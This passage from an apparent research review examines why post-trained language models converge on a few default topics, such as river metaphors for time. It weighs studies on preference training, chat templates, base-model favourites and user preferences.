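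This result is more hopeful than the one for stories, but the two are compatible. A new image is enough to make a one-sentence metaphor different, whereas stories with different characters and settings can still have the same plot.

### How much depends on the model, the wording and chance?

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) estimated these contributions with a standard creativity test. Twelve models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, listed uses for a plastic bottle. Each model answered each of ten prompts 100 times. The prompts included a plain instruction, a creative persona and a version with spelling mistakes. Software rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5 and counted the ideas in each response.

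| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Chance (same model, same prompt) | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |

The prompt affected originality almost as much as the model did. It had little effect on the number of ideas, which makes sense because none of the prompts asked for more or fewer.

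Every prompt was about a plastic bottle, so the 36.4% measures the effect of wording when the subject stays the same, not how much variety users supply. It also depends on which prompts the researchers included, and ten close paraphrases would probably have produced a much smaller figure.

Variation in originality scores doesn't measure variety of ideas. A list of garden planters and a list of survival gear could get the same score, and two lists with different scores could share most of their ideas. Chance probably affects single ideas more than the table suggests, because Haase and colleagues scored each response by averaging over all its ideas, typically about 48, which evens out much of the random variation.

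An experiment on naming the subject should keep the rest of the prompt the same in both conditions. Otherwise, changing "write a story" to "write an original, surprising story about a strike" would combine the effect of naming the subject with the effect of asking for originality.

### When a vaguer request produces more variety

Programming is a useful contrast because a complete specification leaves only one correct behaviour. A vague task should therefore produce more variety than a precise one. Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*.

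In one of their examples, the task is to write a function that finds the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text, but "maximum" isn't defined for such a list. Claude's functions consistently returned the largest number, whole or decimal, while the task's tests required the largest whole number.

The main experiment used versions of standard programming tasks that other researchers had deliberately made vague. Each model wrote ten programs for each task, and programs that gave identical outputs on the same test inputs counted as one behaviour. The measure of inconsistency was the chance that two randomly chosen programs for a task would give different outputs on a random test input. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was on average 2.79 times as high for the vague tasks as for the originals.

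That average combines tasks where vagueness produced more variety with many where the model kept to one interpretation. On MBPP, a set of 378 short Python tasks, all ten programs behaved alike on 50.3% to 73.0% of the vague tasks, depending on the model and on whether the description was ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. With 25 programs per task, the range was 23.8% to 61.6%. Ten matching programs don't prove that the model had no alternative, because such a small sample can miss a rarer behaviour.

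Removing detail makes requests more similar to one another, which reduces between-prompt diversity. It also gives the model more to decide, which can increase within-prompt diversity. The first effect can explain why scientific abstracts became more alike when ChatGPT had less information, since the abstracts answered different requests. The ten programs answered the same request, so the differences among them are within-prompt diversity.

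Consistency was also a poor sign that the model had understood the task. On 23% to 55% of the vague MBPP tasks, all ten programs behaved alike and were wrong, compared with about 10% of the original tasks. Some coding tools ask the user to clarify only when a model's programs behave differently. In a simulation with GPT-4.1-mini, Richter and Papadakis found that such a tool would have returned a wrong program without asking on 11% to 49.7% of the vague tasks, depending on the benchmark. The vague descriptions were artificial, so these rates may differ for real requests.

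## Why do trained assistants settle on so few topics?

A model that compares time to a river nine times out of ten has put most of its probability on one acceptable answer among many. The usual explanation is training on people's preferences. Researchers have also studied what happens just before an assistant starts its answer, the chat template, and the base model. These explanations could all be partly true, but some have much better evidence than others.

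### Odds that exist before the first word

Post-training made a model's starting odds for different topics much more lopsided in all eight areas that Asvin G. and Lindsey tested, with fifty answers to one open request in each. They describe the post-trained model as committing to a single topic before it writes anything, but their answers don't support that stronger claim. The model has only the request to work from before the first token, and the request was the same all fifty times, so the model's internal state was the same too. If the answers to "Think of a food" named more than one food, the random draws during the answer must have decided between them.

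The test with forced openings is another way to measure the same lopsidedness. The researchers took the words "Haggis is" from the model's own answer to "Describe haggis", placed them after both that request and "Think of a food", and measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities in each case. If the model favours pizza, this opening forces it away from its usual answer to "Think of a food" but not to "Describe haggis", so the entropy should be higher after the open request.

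The paper contradicts itself. According to one sentence in the main text, the post-trained model's entropy is higher after the specific request, but according to the abstract and a figure caption, it is higher after the open request. The caption is almost certainly right, because Asvin G. and Lindsey then report the reverse for the base model and suggest that the haggis opening narrows a request that otherwise leaves everything open. Their account only makes sense if the base model was more certain after the open request and the post-trained model was less certain after it.

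Extra uncertainty doesn't require a stored plan, though. In another experiment, the researchers added a single token to a fixed text and found that the entropy of the next prediction changed roughly in line with how surprising the token was:

ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + b

Here H is the entropy before the token, ΔH is the change after it, S is the token's surprise (minus the logarithm of its probability), and a and b are fitted constants. "Haggis" is a surprising word for a model that is more likely to write "pizza", so forcing it as the opening could raise the entropy even without any planning by the model.

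A further experiment looks more like evidence of a plan. The researchers told Llama-3.1-70B there was a 50% chance that they had written the beginning of its answer, and asked it to answer and then judge whether they had. When they supplied the opening after an open request, the model assigned a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 to the verdict "prefilled" in the five areas they examined. When they then replaced the model's stored representation of the open request with its representation of the matching specific request, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

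However, the inserted representation came from a request that named haggis, so the model may simply have checked that an answer about haggis fits "Describe haggis". It is more telling that the model initially treated "Haggis is" as suspect after "Think of a food", since haggis is a good answer. Even this might come from the phrasing, because an assistant would more naturally begin by announcing its choice. There is strong evidence for lopsided odds and suggestive evidence for a stored decision, but neither explains why the odds favour pizza.

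### The assistant's turn

The chat template noticeably affects which topics a model chooses. When Kwon and Zou removed it from the request for a metaphor about time, the responses moved from rivers and weavers to a wider range of images. They had expected similar responses with and without the template, since the words of the request were the same.

The evidence is a two-dimensional map of the answers' embeddings and some examples. It doesn't include a count of how often each image appears, so we can't tell how far the share of river metaphors fell. Some of the spread on the map may also come from answers that aren't metaphors, because without a template, a model can treat "Write a metaphor about time." as one item in a list of writing exercises and continue with the next item.

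Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that, in simulated conversations, five post-trained models were much less uncertain about the next token during the assistant's turns than during the user's. For Llama-3.1-70B, the median entropy was 0.02 (effectively 1.02 choices for the next token) on its own chat answers and 1.74 (5.7 choices) on web text without a template.

That comparison mixes the effect of the role with the effect of authorship, because other people wrote the web text. To separate them, the researchers gave the model answers to 20 questions, some its own and some by four other models. They presented the answers as an assistant's turn, a user's turn or plain text. The assistant format and the model's own authorship each lowered the entropy. For the base model, entropy was not especially low on its own text, and format had only a modest effect. Entropy was lowest for the default assistant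 and slightly higher when the instructions gave the model another character, such as a pirate.

Low entropy in the assistant's turn is only indirect evidence about topics, because a model can assign high probability to every word it writes and still vary its subjects. It does suggest that the template triggers something learned in training. In OLMo 3 32B, the model's extra certainty about its own text first appeared after supervised training, and only in the assistant's turn. Preference training extended it to text outside that turn.

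### How a bonus for typical text would narrow the choice

*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) offers a mathematical argument for blaming preference training. Suppose that people who rate answers give slightly higher marks to text that feels familiar. The reward for an answer y to a request x is then

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and α sets the size of the bonus. The paper measures how typical an answer is by the probability that the base model gives it, π_ref(y | x). It also adds a noise term that depends only on the request, so it doesn't affect the choice between answers.

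Training then looks for the distribution π with the highest average reward that doesn't stray too far from the base model. A penalty enforces the second condition. It is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's answers. For a single request, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

with probabilities that add up to one. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The derivative, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β, must therefore be the same for every answer, and solving for π gives

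π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Substituting the reward with its bonus for typical text gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among answers that are equally good, the last factor is the same for all and drops out. What remains is the base model's distribution raised to a power greater than one. If α is as large as β, the exponent is 2, and if α is twice as large, it is 3. The effect on three equally good answers, each on a different topic, looks like this:

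| | Base model | Exponent 2 | Exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 50% | 66% | 78% |
| Library | 30% | 24% | 17% |
| Market | 20% | 11% | 5% |
| Effective number of topics | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Raising each answer's probability to the third power, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1, has the same effect as a temperature of one-third applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. In this account, a slight preference among raters for familiar text is enough to make a model favor lighthouses, even if the raters have no particular liking for them, because nothing else distinguishes the answers.

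The exponent can change the ranking of topics even though it preserves the ranking of individual answers. Suppose a base model sets 40% of its stories in lighthouses and 60% in markets. The lighthouse stories come in only four versions, each with a probability of 10%, while the market stories come in 60 versions, each with a probability of 1%. With an exponent of 3, lighthouses rise to 98.5% of the stories. Sharpening therefore favours subjects that the model usually writes about in the same few ways. Lighthouse stories might well fit this pattern, but nobody seems to have measured it.

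To check whether raters reward typical text, the researchers used HelpSteer, a collection of answers rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

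However, two answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity or organisation. A base model may also assign higher probability to clear writing, so part of α could be a reward for clarity. The evidence also concerns how typical a text is as a whole. The experiment didn't compare equally good stories about different subjects, such as a lighthouse and a market.

The HelpSteer estimate of α, 0.57, can't be used directly in the formula because the test used log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer. The difference is large for long answers. With an illustrative β of 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 if the bonus depends on the whole answer's log-probability, but 1.03 if it depends on the average per token and all the answers have 200 tokens. The bias in the ratings seems real, but the HelpSteer result doesn't establish that it is strong enough to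 make stories repetitive.

The other factor in the formula can have just as large an effect. If β is 0.1 and raters score the market story 0.2 higher than the other two, its share rises from 20% to 65%, even without any bonus for typical text. An assistant that became narrower during preference training could therefore have learned from a small, specific preference among raters, and the narrowing alone wouldn't show which kind of preference caused it.

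A story's topic can be worded in many ways, but a one-word answer has only one wording, so sharpening should leave the base model's most common answer on top. Parikh's one-word test gives this prediction mixed support. The base model's ranking of popular answers often matched the other models' most common answers, but "serendipity" rose to the top only with supervised training, before preference training began.

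### Narrowing before preference training

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found much the same order of events on a larger set of requests. They took the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and collected 50 answers to each from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models of two sizes, at three stages of post-training. After supervised training alone, answers to the same request already had a mean cosine similarity of 0.71 to 0.81. By the end of post-training, it was 0.81 to 0.84. The requests with the most uniform answers after supervised training almost always had the most uniform answers later.

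If the remaining variety is measured as one minus the similarity, preference training removed about a third of it in the Tülu models and 13% to 15% in the OLMo models. Fortier and colleagues call the later increases in similarity modest, which understates the change in the Tülu models. Their comparison can't show what supervised training did because it leaves out the base models, which don't reliably answer requests.

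*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* includes the base model, the starting point for post-training. The study used 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, on 15 tasks that included stories, summaries, mathematics and code. The versions belong to three lines of training, called Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. Think models reason before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Both lines went through supervised training, preference training and reinforcement learning, while the RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

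In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a larger OLMo model through the same three stages. They cut off human-written short stories at four points and had the model write five continuations from each point. Because all five start from the same text, the variation in their style is within-prompt diversity.

The table shows how much variety remained after each stage, as a percentage of the base model's. Variety is measured by the average distance between embeddings in the Olmo 3 7B rows and by the variance in embeddings of style in the last row.

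| Model | Supervised training | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | None | None | 93% |
| OLMo 32B, story continuations | 83% | 37–43% | 37–43% |

No single training stage accounts for the loss of variety in every row. Think lost most of its variety in supervised training and hardly any afterwards, whereas the larger model kept most of its variety until preference training. The last row may understate how much supervised training affects default topics, because the prompt included a long passage of someone else's story, which already set the subject. Li and colleagues also gave the base model only the story, but gave the later versions a chat template with instructions. The step from supervised to preference training is therefore a cleaner comparison, and variance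 fell by about half there.

The difference between Think and Instruct may come from their training data. Think's supervised training used about 2.3 million examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Instruct started from the version of Think that had finished supervised training, and the new examples restored a median 40% of the variety that version had lost. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data sources, because Instruct was trained on both sets and the sets differ in other ways, such as the removal of reasoning. But it does show that more supervised training can widen a model's output as well as narrow it.

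The examples used in supervised training were written by chat models that had been through post-training of their own. If a preference for typical text had already narrowed what these teacher models write about, a student model would pick up that narrowness in supervised training, before seeing any preferences. The early narrowing in Olmo is therefore evidence against preference training as the immediate cause in this model, but not against the teachers' preference training as an earlier cause. Training a model on examples written entirely by people would be a better test.

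The RL-Zero models show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce variety much. The kind of reward mattered somewhat. Models rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while models rewarded for working code kept 88%. None of them was rewarded for good fiction, though, and their stories didn't clearly improve. On story prompts they kept about all of the variety, but a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

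Stories from Think and Instruct beat the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Over the same training, Think's wording became much more varied, rising from 0.23 to 0.80 on a measure of distinct word sequences. Two stories could therefore share few phrases and still seem alike to a user.

Some of the variety that post-training removes is variety in mistakes. To account for this, the researchers compared only the correct answers on six tasks whose answers a program can check. Among correct answers, 83% of the loss of variety remained on a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% remained on one set of programming problems. Stories have no such check, so nobody knows how much of the base model's range in fiction consisted of stories that no reader would want.

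The researchers also ruled out the explanation that reasoning before the answer makes a model converge. When they forced the Think models to skip their reasoning, accuracy dropped on the harder tasks, but the answers became no more varied, apart from small increases on instruction-following and stories. On stories, embedding distance rose from about 0.20 to 0.25, compared with 0.54 for the base model.

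### Training and the quiet tone

Li and colleagues' results may also help explain the contemplative mood of free essays. A classifier labelled the main emotion of each sentence in continuations of 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*.

| Emotion | Human authors | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

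The base model's stories had more conflict than the human authors' stories, but after post-training they had much less. Topics also changed at a more even pace within each story. Compared with the human text, the size of the jumps in meaning between consecutive sentences varied 8% less for the base model, 15% less after supervised training and 22% less at the end of post-training. The average jump was no smaller, so the stories moved as fast as before but with less contrast between slow passages and sudden turns.

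The model also adapted less to the text it was continuing, keeping much the same mood whether the story was tense and literary or casual and amateur. Li and colleagues used two other collections, one from a writing workshop and one from a public website. The combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity differed between the three collections by up to 17.8 percentage points among human authors, but by 3.3 points in the final model's continuations.

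Post-training also lowered emotional intensity in three other model families, but by much less. For the *New Yorker* stories, the combined share ended between 33% and 39%, compared with 41% for the human authors and about 20% for OLMo. Emotional intensity this low may therefore be particular to OLMo's training. Li and colleagues say their measurements show where the change occurs but not why, since raters with conventional tastes and training on task-oriented examples could each produce it.

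### Is the favourite already in the base model?

Fortier and colleagues argue that the favourites already exist in the base model and that post-training only reveals and strengthens them. To test this, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Base on 950 ordinary examples of requests and answers, plus 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 metaphors used the five subjects they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images they expected for those subjects.

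The resulting model still favoured certain images. Across 100 metaphors for each subject, the most common image accounted for 39% on average, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. The examples hadn't contained these images, so the preference presumably came from the base model. However, Claude wrote the 30 example metaphors and might have passed on some of its preferences without using the same images.

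The researchers then added one metaphor for each tested subject to the training data. When the metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image's share stayed between 1% and 12%. Unlikely foods did not show up in the answers. One training example compared time to a sandwich, but no answer mentioned a sandwich even after the model had gone through the training data fourteen times.

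Supervised training can introduce a favourite as well as amplify one, although Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only amplify an existing one. In their own follow-up, the model started comparing time to a sandwich when the training data contained five to seven copies of that metaphor. Seven copies are less than 1% of the examples, and commercial developers train on millions of examples, many of them written by models that share the same habits. A fairer conclusion is that a favourite needs far fewer training examples if the base model already leans towards it.

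A change to the prompt can make models' answers more alike without any further training. Three base models gave varied answers, including a rubber band and a worm, when asked to complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Adding "Sure! Happy to help." before the sentence made the answers much more alike, and the same happened with the other four subjects. The table gives the most common image in each case.

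| Subject | Llama 3.1 8B Base | OLMo 3 7B Base | Qwen3 8B Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River (87%) | Thief (85%) | Thief (76%) |
| Nostalgia | Time machine (30%) | Blanket (31%) | Ghost (16%) |
| Doubt | Shadow (51%) | Shadow (30%) | Shadow (37%) |
| Language | Bridge (21%) | Bridge (56%) | Bridge (43%) |
| Hope | Light (33%) | Candle (29%) | Lighthouse (34%) |

A base model can evidently be as narrow as an assistant. It is harder to say whether the narrowness was there all along, because a prompt can suggest how conventional the answer should be. In another version, the researchers put three example metaphors before the sentence. When the examples were well known, Llama described time as a river in 82% of its answers and as a thief in 17%. When they were less common, such as a comparison to a kettle, the river fell to 27% and the model used 26 images besides the river and the thief.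 A polite opening may also cue a conventional answer, as the well-known examples did.

The cue "Sure! Happy to help." is typical of chatbots, and recent base models have learned from web pages that include a good deal of chatbot output. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge, may have been trained on more assistant-like text. If so, some of the topics that seem to be a base model's own defaults could be copied from earlier assistants, and post-training would again be a possible cause.

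These results are easier to reconcile with those of Li and colleagues if a base model's variety depends largely on its uncertainty about what kind of text it is writing. The style of Li and colleagues' base model varied six times as much from story to story as the human authors' did, so its output was varied by default. Differences between kinds of document can add variety, just as differences between prompts do.

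Suppose a base model is equally likely to continue a bare line as a poem, a song, a school worksheet or an advertisement, and always uses the same image for time in each kind of document, with a different image for each kind. The effective number of images is then 4. If the context makes clear that the text is a worksheet, the number falls to 1. Training a model to write only assistants' answers would reduce the number in the same way, even if the image for each kind of document stayed the same. This account also fits the wider range of metaphors without a chat template, since removing the template makes the kind of document uncertain again.

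Learning which kind of text to write can't fully explain the loss of variety, because variety kept falling after the models had learned this. Olmo 3 7B Instruct fell from 62% to 39% of the base model's variety during preference training, and the larger model's story continuations lost about half of their remaining variety. Both comparisons were between versions that were already assistants.

Training can also change which topics are favourites. OLMo 3 7B Base called time a thief in 85% of its answers after the polite opening, so at most 15% could have described it as a river. Fortier and colleagues print one metaphor about time from each post-trained version of the same model, and all three describe a river. Three sentences are a small sample, but the river was also by far the most common image in the much larger collections from other assistants. Supervised training seems to have replaced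 the base model's favourite in this case.

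## Do default topics match what users want?

No published study appears to have directly tested whether default topics match what users want. Such a test would ask people which subject they had in mind, give some of them that subject and others the model's default, and compare how satisfied they were. The existing evidence covers the subjects people request, the ratings they give, and the choices they make when offered options, all of which people call "user preference". These can differ for the same person. Someone who asked for a story about dragons last week might type "write a story" today, give the resulting lighthouse story a good rating, and still have picked a bakery if the chatbot had offered a choice.

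| Kind of preference | Available evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What people ask for | Studies of chatbot use | People who named no subject |
| How people rate answers | Ratings of answers and conversations | The subjects that people didn't get |
| What people would have chosen if asked | Experiments that remove details from a request | Stories and other free writing |

### What people ask for

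Practical advice is the largest category of consumer requests to ChatGPT, at 28.1%. Writing fell from 34% to 21% of requests between July 2024 and October 2026, and coding help is down to 4.6%. Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) reports these figures from OpenAI. A companion article, Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026), reports that the share of work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. A falling share doesn't mean fewer requests, since people use ChatGPT more often over time and for a broader range of tasks, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

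Most of these categories describe a kind of help, not a subject. Practical advice, for example, can be about a rash or a mortgage. The 165 work activities in OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) have the same limitation, since "developing marketing content" could involve any product. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* sorts 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations by subject. A US panel shared them between July 2025 and June 2026. Health is the largest of the 28 subjects, at about one conversation in ten, and rises to about one in eight at 5 or 6 in the morning.

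Subjects also differ between countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who shared their complete ChatGPT histories. Software grouped each country's conversations into 36 to 53 topics.

| Country | Personal use | Some of the largest topics |
|---|---|---|
| India | 61.5% | Health (8.0%), earning money online (5.7%) |
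| Nigeria | 55.0% | Current affairs (7.0%) |
| Brazil | 63.7% | Health (9.2%), self-reflection (5.5%) |
| Pakistan | 55.4% | Urdu–English translation (7.2%), earning money online (5.9%) |

In Brazil, the largest topic accounts for 9.2% of conversations, so the effective number of topics, by Simpson's index, is at least 10.9. This minimum depends on how finely the researchers divided the topics. The participants were paid online workers, two-thirds of them men, and aren't representative of their countries' populations.

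Users as a group could ask about many topics even if each person asked about only one. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied the individual queries of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same query and vote for the better one. One user's queries formed only four clusters, mostly about history, government and civilisation, while another's formed more than 20.

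The exact counts should be read with some caution. The model that Gârbacea and colleagues fitted to all users together has ten topics, so a count above 20 must come from a separate analysis with its own settings. The number of different queries per user also ranged from 25 to 380. The data are in English only and come from a collection published in 2023. Still, some people plainly have a wider range of interests than others, and a single default can't reflect that.

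It is tempting to compare these requests with what models write when left alone. GPT-OSS wrote about programming or mathematics in just over half of its texts without a chat template, for example, while coding help makes up less than a twentieth of requests to ChatGPT. But someone who asks about a rash wants it to go away, and probably wouldn't choose a story about one. Usage data show which problems people bring to a chatbot, which is weak evidence about what they would like to read. (Models' own preferences are no better a guide, since they rank leisurely questions above the product recommendations that people do ask for.)

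### People who name no subject

Even a perfect record of the subjects people request for stories could mislead a developer about what people want when they just type "write a story", because people with a definite wish are more likely to state it. Suppose 400 people want a story about dragons and 600 want something gentle, and 90% of the first group say so but only 30% of the second do. The record would show 360 requests for dragons and 180 for something gentle, yet 420 of the 460 people who didn't say what they wanted would prefer something gentle.

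| | Named it | Left it open |
|---|---|---|
| Want dragons | 360 | 40 |
| Want something gentle | 180 | 420 |

Dragons are the subject of two-thirds of the requests that name a topic, but only 9% of users who leave the topic open want dragons. If a developer chose the default by counting the requests that name a topic, about nine in ten of the users who rely on it would get a topic they didn't want.

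Real requests could be skewed in the same way. Fan fiction is common among the stories WildChat users asked for, and anyone who wants a particular cartoon character has to name the character. People who leave the subject open may be testing the chatbot, hoping for a surprise, or happy with anything. Some may want something specific and expect the chatbot to guess it.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people are in each group, and the way researchers select prompts makes the question harder to study. For example, Jiang and colleagues built the *Artificial Hivemind* collection only from WildChat queries of 15 to 200 characters, which excludes a request as short as "Write a story" (13 characters).

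### How people rate the answers they get

Jiang and colleagues collected 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended requests and had 25 people rate every answer from 1 to 5, for 18,750 ratings. They also chose ten pairs of answers per request and had 25 people pick the better answer in each pair, for another 12,500 judgements. Datasets of this kind typically have about three judgements per item.

People often disagreed about which answer was better. For some pairs, their judgements were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Different answers often had similar average ratings, so an average can hide how much better an answer suits some people than others.

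Disagreement has to be separated from indifference, because they have opposite implications for a default. If nobody minds whether a story is about a lighthouse or a market, always choosing the lighthouse costs users nothing. If half of them strongly prefer the market, it fails half of them. One of Jiang and colleagues' measures doesn't distinguish these cases:

disagreement = 1 − (max(C₁, C₂) + ½C_tie) / C_total

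C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of people who prefer each answer, and C_tie is the number who call it a tie. The score is nearly the same whether all 25 people call it a tie (0.50) or they split 13 to 12 (0.48). Shannon entropy, the other measure, separates these cases because 25 identical verdicts have an entropy of zero. The entropies were mostly high, so the disagreement was real and not just a large number of ties.

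Jiang and colleagues then compared average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models (which score answers during training) and four models prompted to act as judges. The scores matched the ratings less closely for answers that people rated about equally, and less closely still for answers on which people disagreed. The researchers conclude that reward models may score one answer above others that people like just as much. During training, even a small bias of this kind could make a model default to one subject.

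The conclusion is plausible, but the drop in correlation is not good evidence for it. Correlations fall when the items being compared become more alike. Suppose an automatic score equals the human average plus a random error, and both the human averages and the error have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then 0.71. If researchers keep only answers of similar quality, so that the standard deviation of the human averages falls to 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.45, although the scoring is as accurate as before. Selecting answers that people disagree about could have a similar effect, because ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 average 3.

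Gârbacea and colleagues ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users and compared each ranking with the one for all users. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings but only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry method, which fits all of a user's votes at once. They take this as evidence that overall rankings fail most people. But a user with 25 votes has seen each model only two or three times on average, so one lucky answer can move a model far up that user's list. Some of the apparent difference in taste must therefore be noise, and comparing rankings from two halves of each user's votes would show how much.

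Predicting a user's ranking from topic and writing style together reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry, compared with predicting the average ranking for everyone. The true improvement is probably smaller, because the researchers measured it on the same 18 users they had used to choose the prediction models' settings. The effect of topic alone is unknown because they combined it with style.

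Neither set of ratings tests a default topic. Jiang and colleagues' raters judged answers to other people's requests, and the requests printed in the paper already name a subject. The raters also judged only one answer or one pair at a time, so they had no reason to mark down a river metaphor because many other answers used one.

### The Athena test

The closest to a direct comparison is a study from 2020, before modern chatbots. Athena was a voice system that a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, built for the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for conversational programs. Its replies came from several components, many partly scripted, and it handled only a limited set of subjects well. Harrison, Juraska and colleagues (2020), in *Athena*, tested whether people would rather pick their own subjects.

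Each of 32 people had two conversations with the chatbot Athena. In the first they could choose any topic. In the second they had to choose from eight that Athena handled well: dinosaurs, animals, astronomy, sports, movies, music, nutrition and books. People gave higher ratings to the first conversation (p = 0.02, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if the choice of topic made no difference). The designers had expected higher ratings for the second, because Athena would be more fluent.

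However, everyone had the free-choice conversation first, so people may have rated the second one lower because they were bored or the novelty had worn off. People also chose the second topic from a list, so it wasn't a true default. If restricting the choice lowers ratings, removing it might lower them further, but the study didn't test that.

People in the first test didn't agree on which subjects Athena should add, so the designers improved what it could say about the existing eight and repeated the test with 54 people. Ratings for conversations on the listed topics rose by 17%, while ratings for free-choice conversations didn't change. People's sense of control over the conversation also rose by 51%, although the list was the same. Some of what people disliked in the first test may have been dull conversation, which a developer can fix without offering more subjects. The comparison is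 less secure because the two tests used different people.

### What people leave unsaid

Ratings can't show what people would have chosen if the chatbot had asked. Researchers usually study such unstated wishes by starting with a complete request, removing part of it, and checking whether the answer still meets the original requirements.

Yang and colleagues tested what happens when developers' instructions for business tasks leave out a requirement. The rate at which models met the requirement fell by 22.6% on average, and by as much as 93.1% for some requirements. Newer versions of a model didn't always do better at meeting unstated requirements. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. An update can therefore remove a default that suits users, even if nobody announced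 it as a change of style.

The unstated requirements in that study were plausible ones that at least one of three annotators considered important, so they may not match what any actual user wants. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied real users of research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Three junior researchers used one such agent for two weeks, and the study collected 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a question after reading the answer. In 176 of these, the final question contained something the first one had left out.

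| Missing from the first question | Share of the 176 |
|---|---|
| Scope, such as a period or place | 45% |
| A precise technical term | 37% |
| A preference about the answer, such as what to compare | 33% |

Wen and colleagues selected cases in which people had reworded the question, so 176 out of 203 is too high an estimate of how often first questions are incomplete. Some of the missing details may not have been things people already knew they wanted. They may not have learned a technical term yet, or may discover what they want only by reading an answer that doesn't provide it. Similarly, someone who asks for a story with no subject in mind could realise only after reading about a lighthouse keeper that they would have preferred a comedy.

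Wen and colleagues then removed details of these kinds from nearly 900 benchmark questions, such as by replacing "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". Three agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools, answered both versions, and a judge model scored every answer against the original question. Scores fell substantially when scope or technical terms were missing, but usually fell less when preferences were missing. For the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the citations supported the text about as well as they did with the original questions. So an agent can write an accurate, well-sourced report on something slightly different from what the person wanted to know.

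The agents seldom asked for the missing information. Most often they gave no sign of noticing the gap, and when they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued. Their search queries also contained more words that appeared neither in the question nor in anything they had read. Wen and colleagues suggest these words came from the agents' training, which would make them a factual counterpart to the lighthouse, though the words could have other sources.

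A wrong guess would matter less if users could easily correct it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found that correction worked poorly. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. Across six tasks, including code and database queries, the scores of 15 models were on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. (The paper's introduction gives a smaller drop, from 90% to 65%.) The models tended to guess the missing details early, attempt a full answer, and then rely too much on that attempt.

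This probably overstates the difficulty for stories, because a request like "Make it about dragons instead" replaces the subject completely, while a detail added late in a programming task has to fit with everything already written. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recover better.

### Would more variety help?

If a default fails many people, it may seem that a more varied model would satisfy more of them. On a first answer, it often wouldn't. Suppose 40% of the people who type "write a story" want subject A, 35% want B and 25% want C, and the model can't tell who wants what. If it picks each subject i with probability qᵢ, and a share pᵢ of people want that subject, the share it satisfies is

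Σ pᵢ qᵢ

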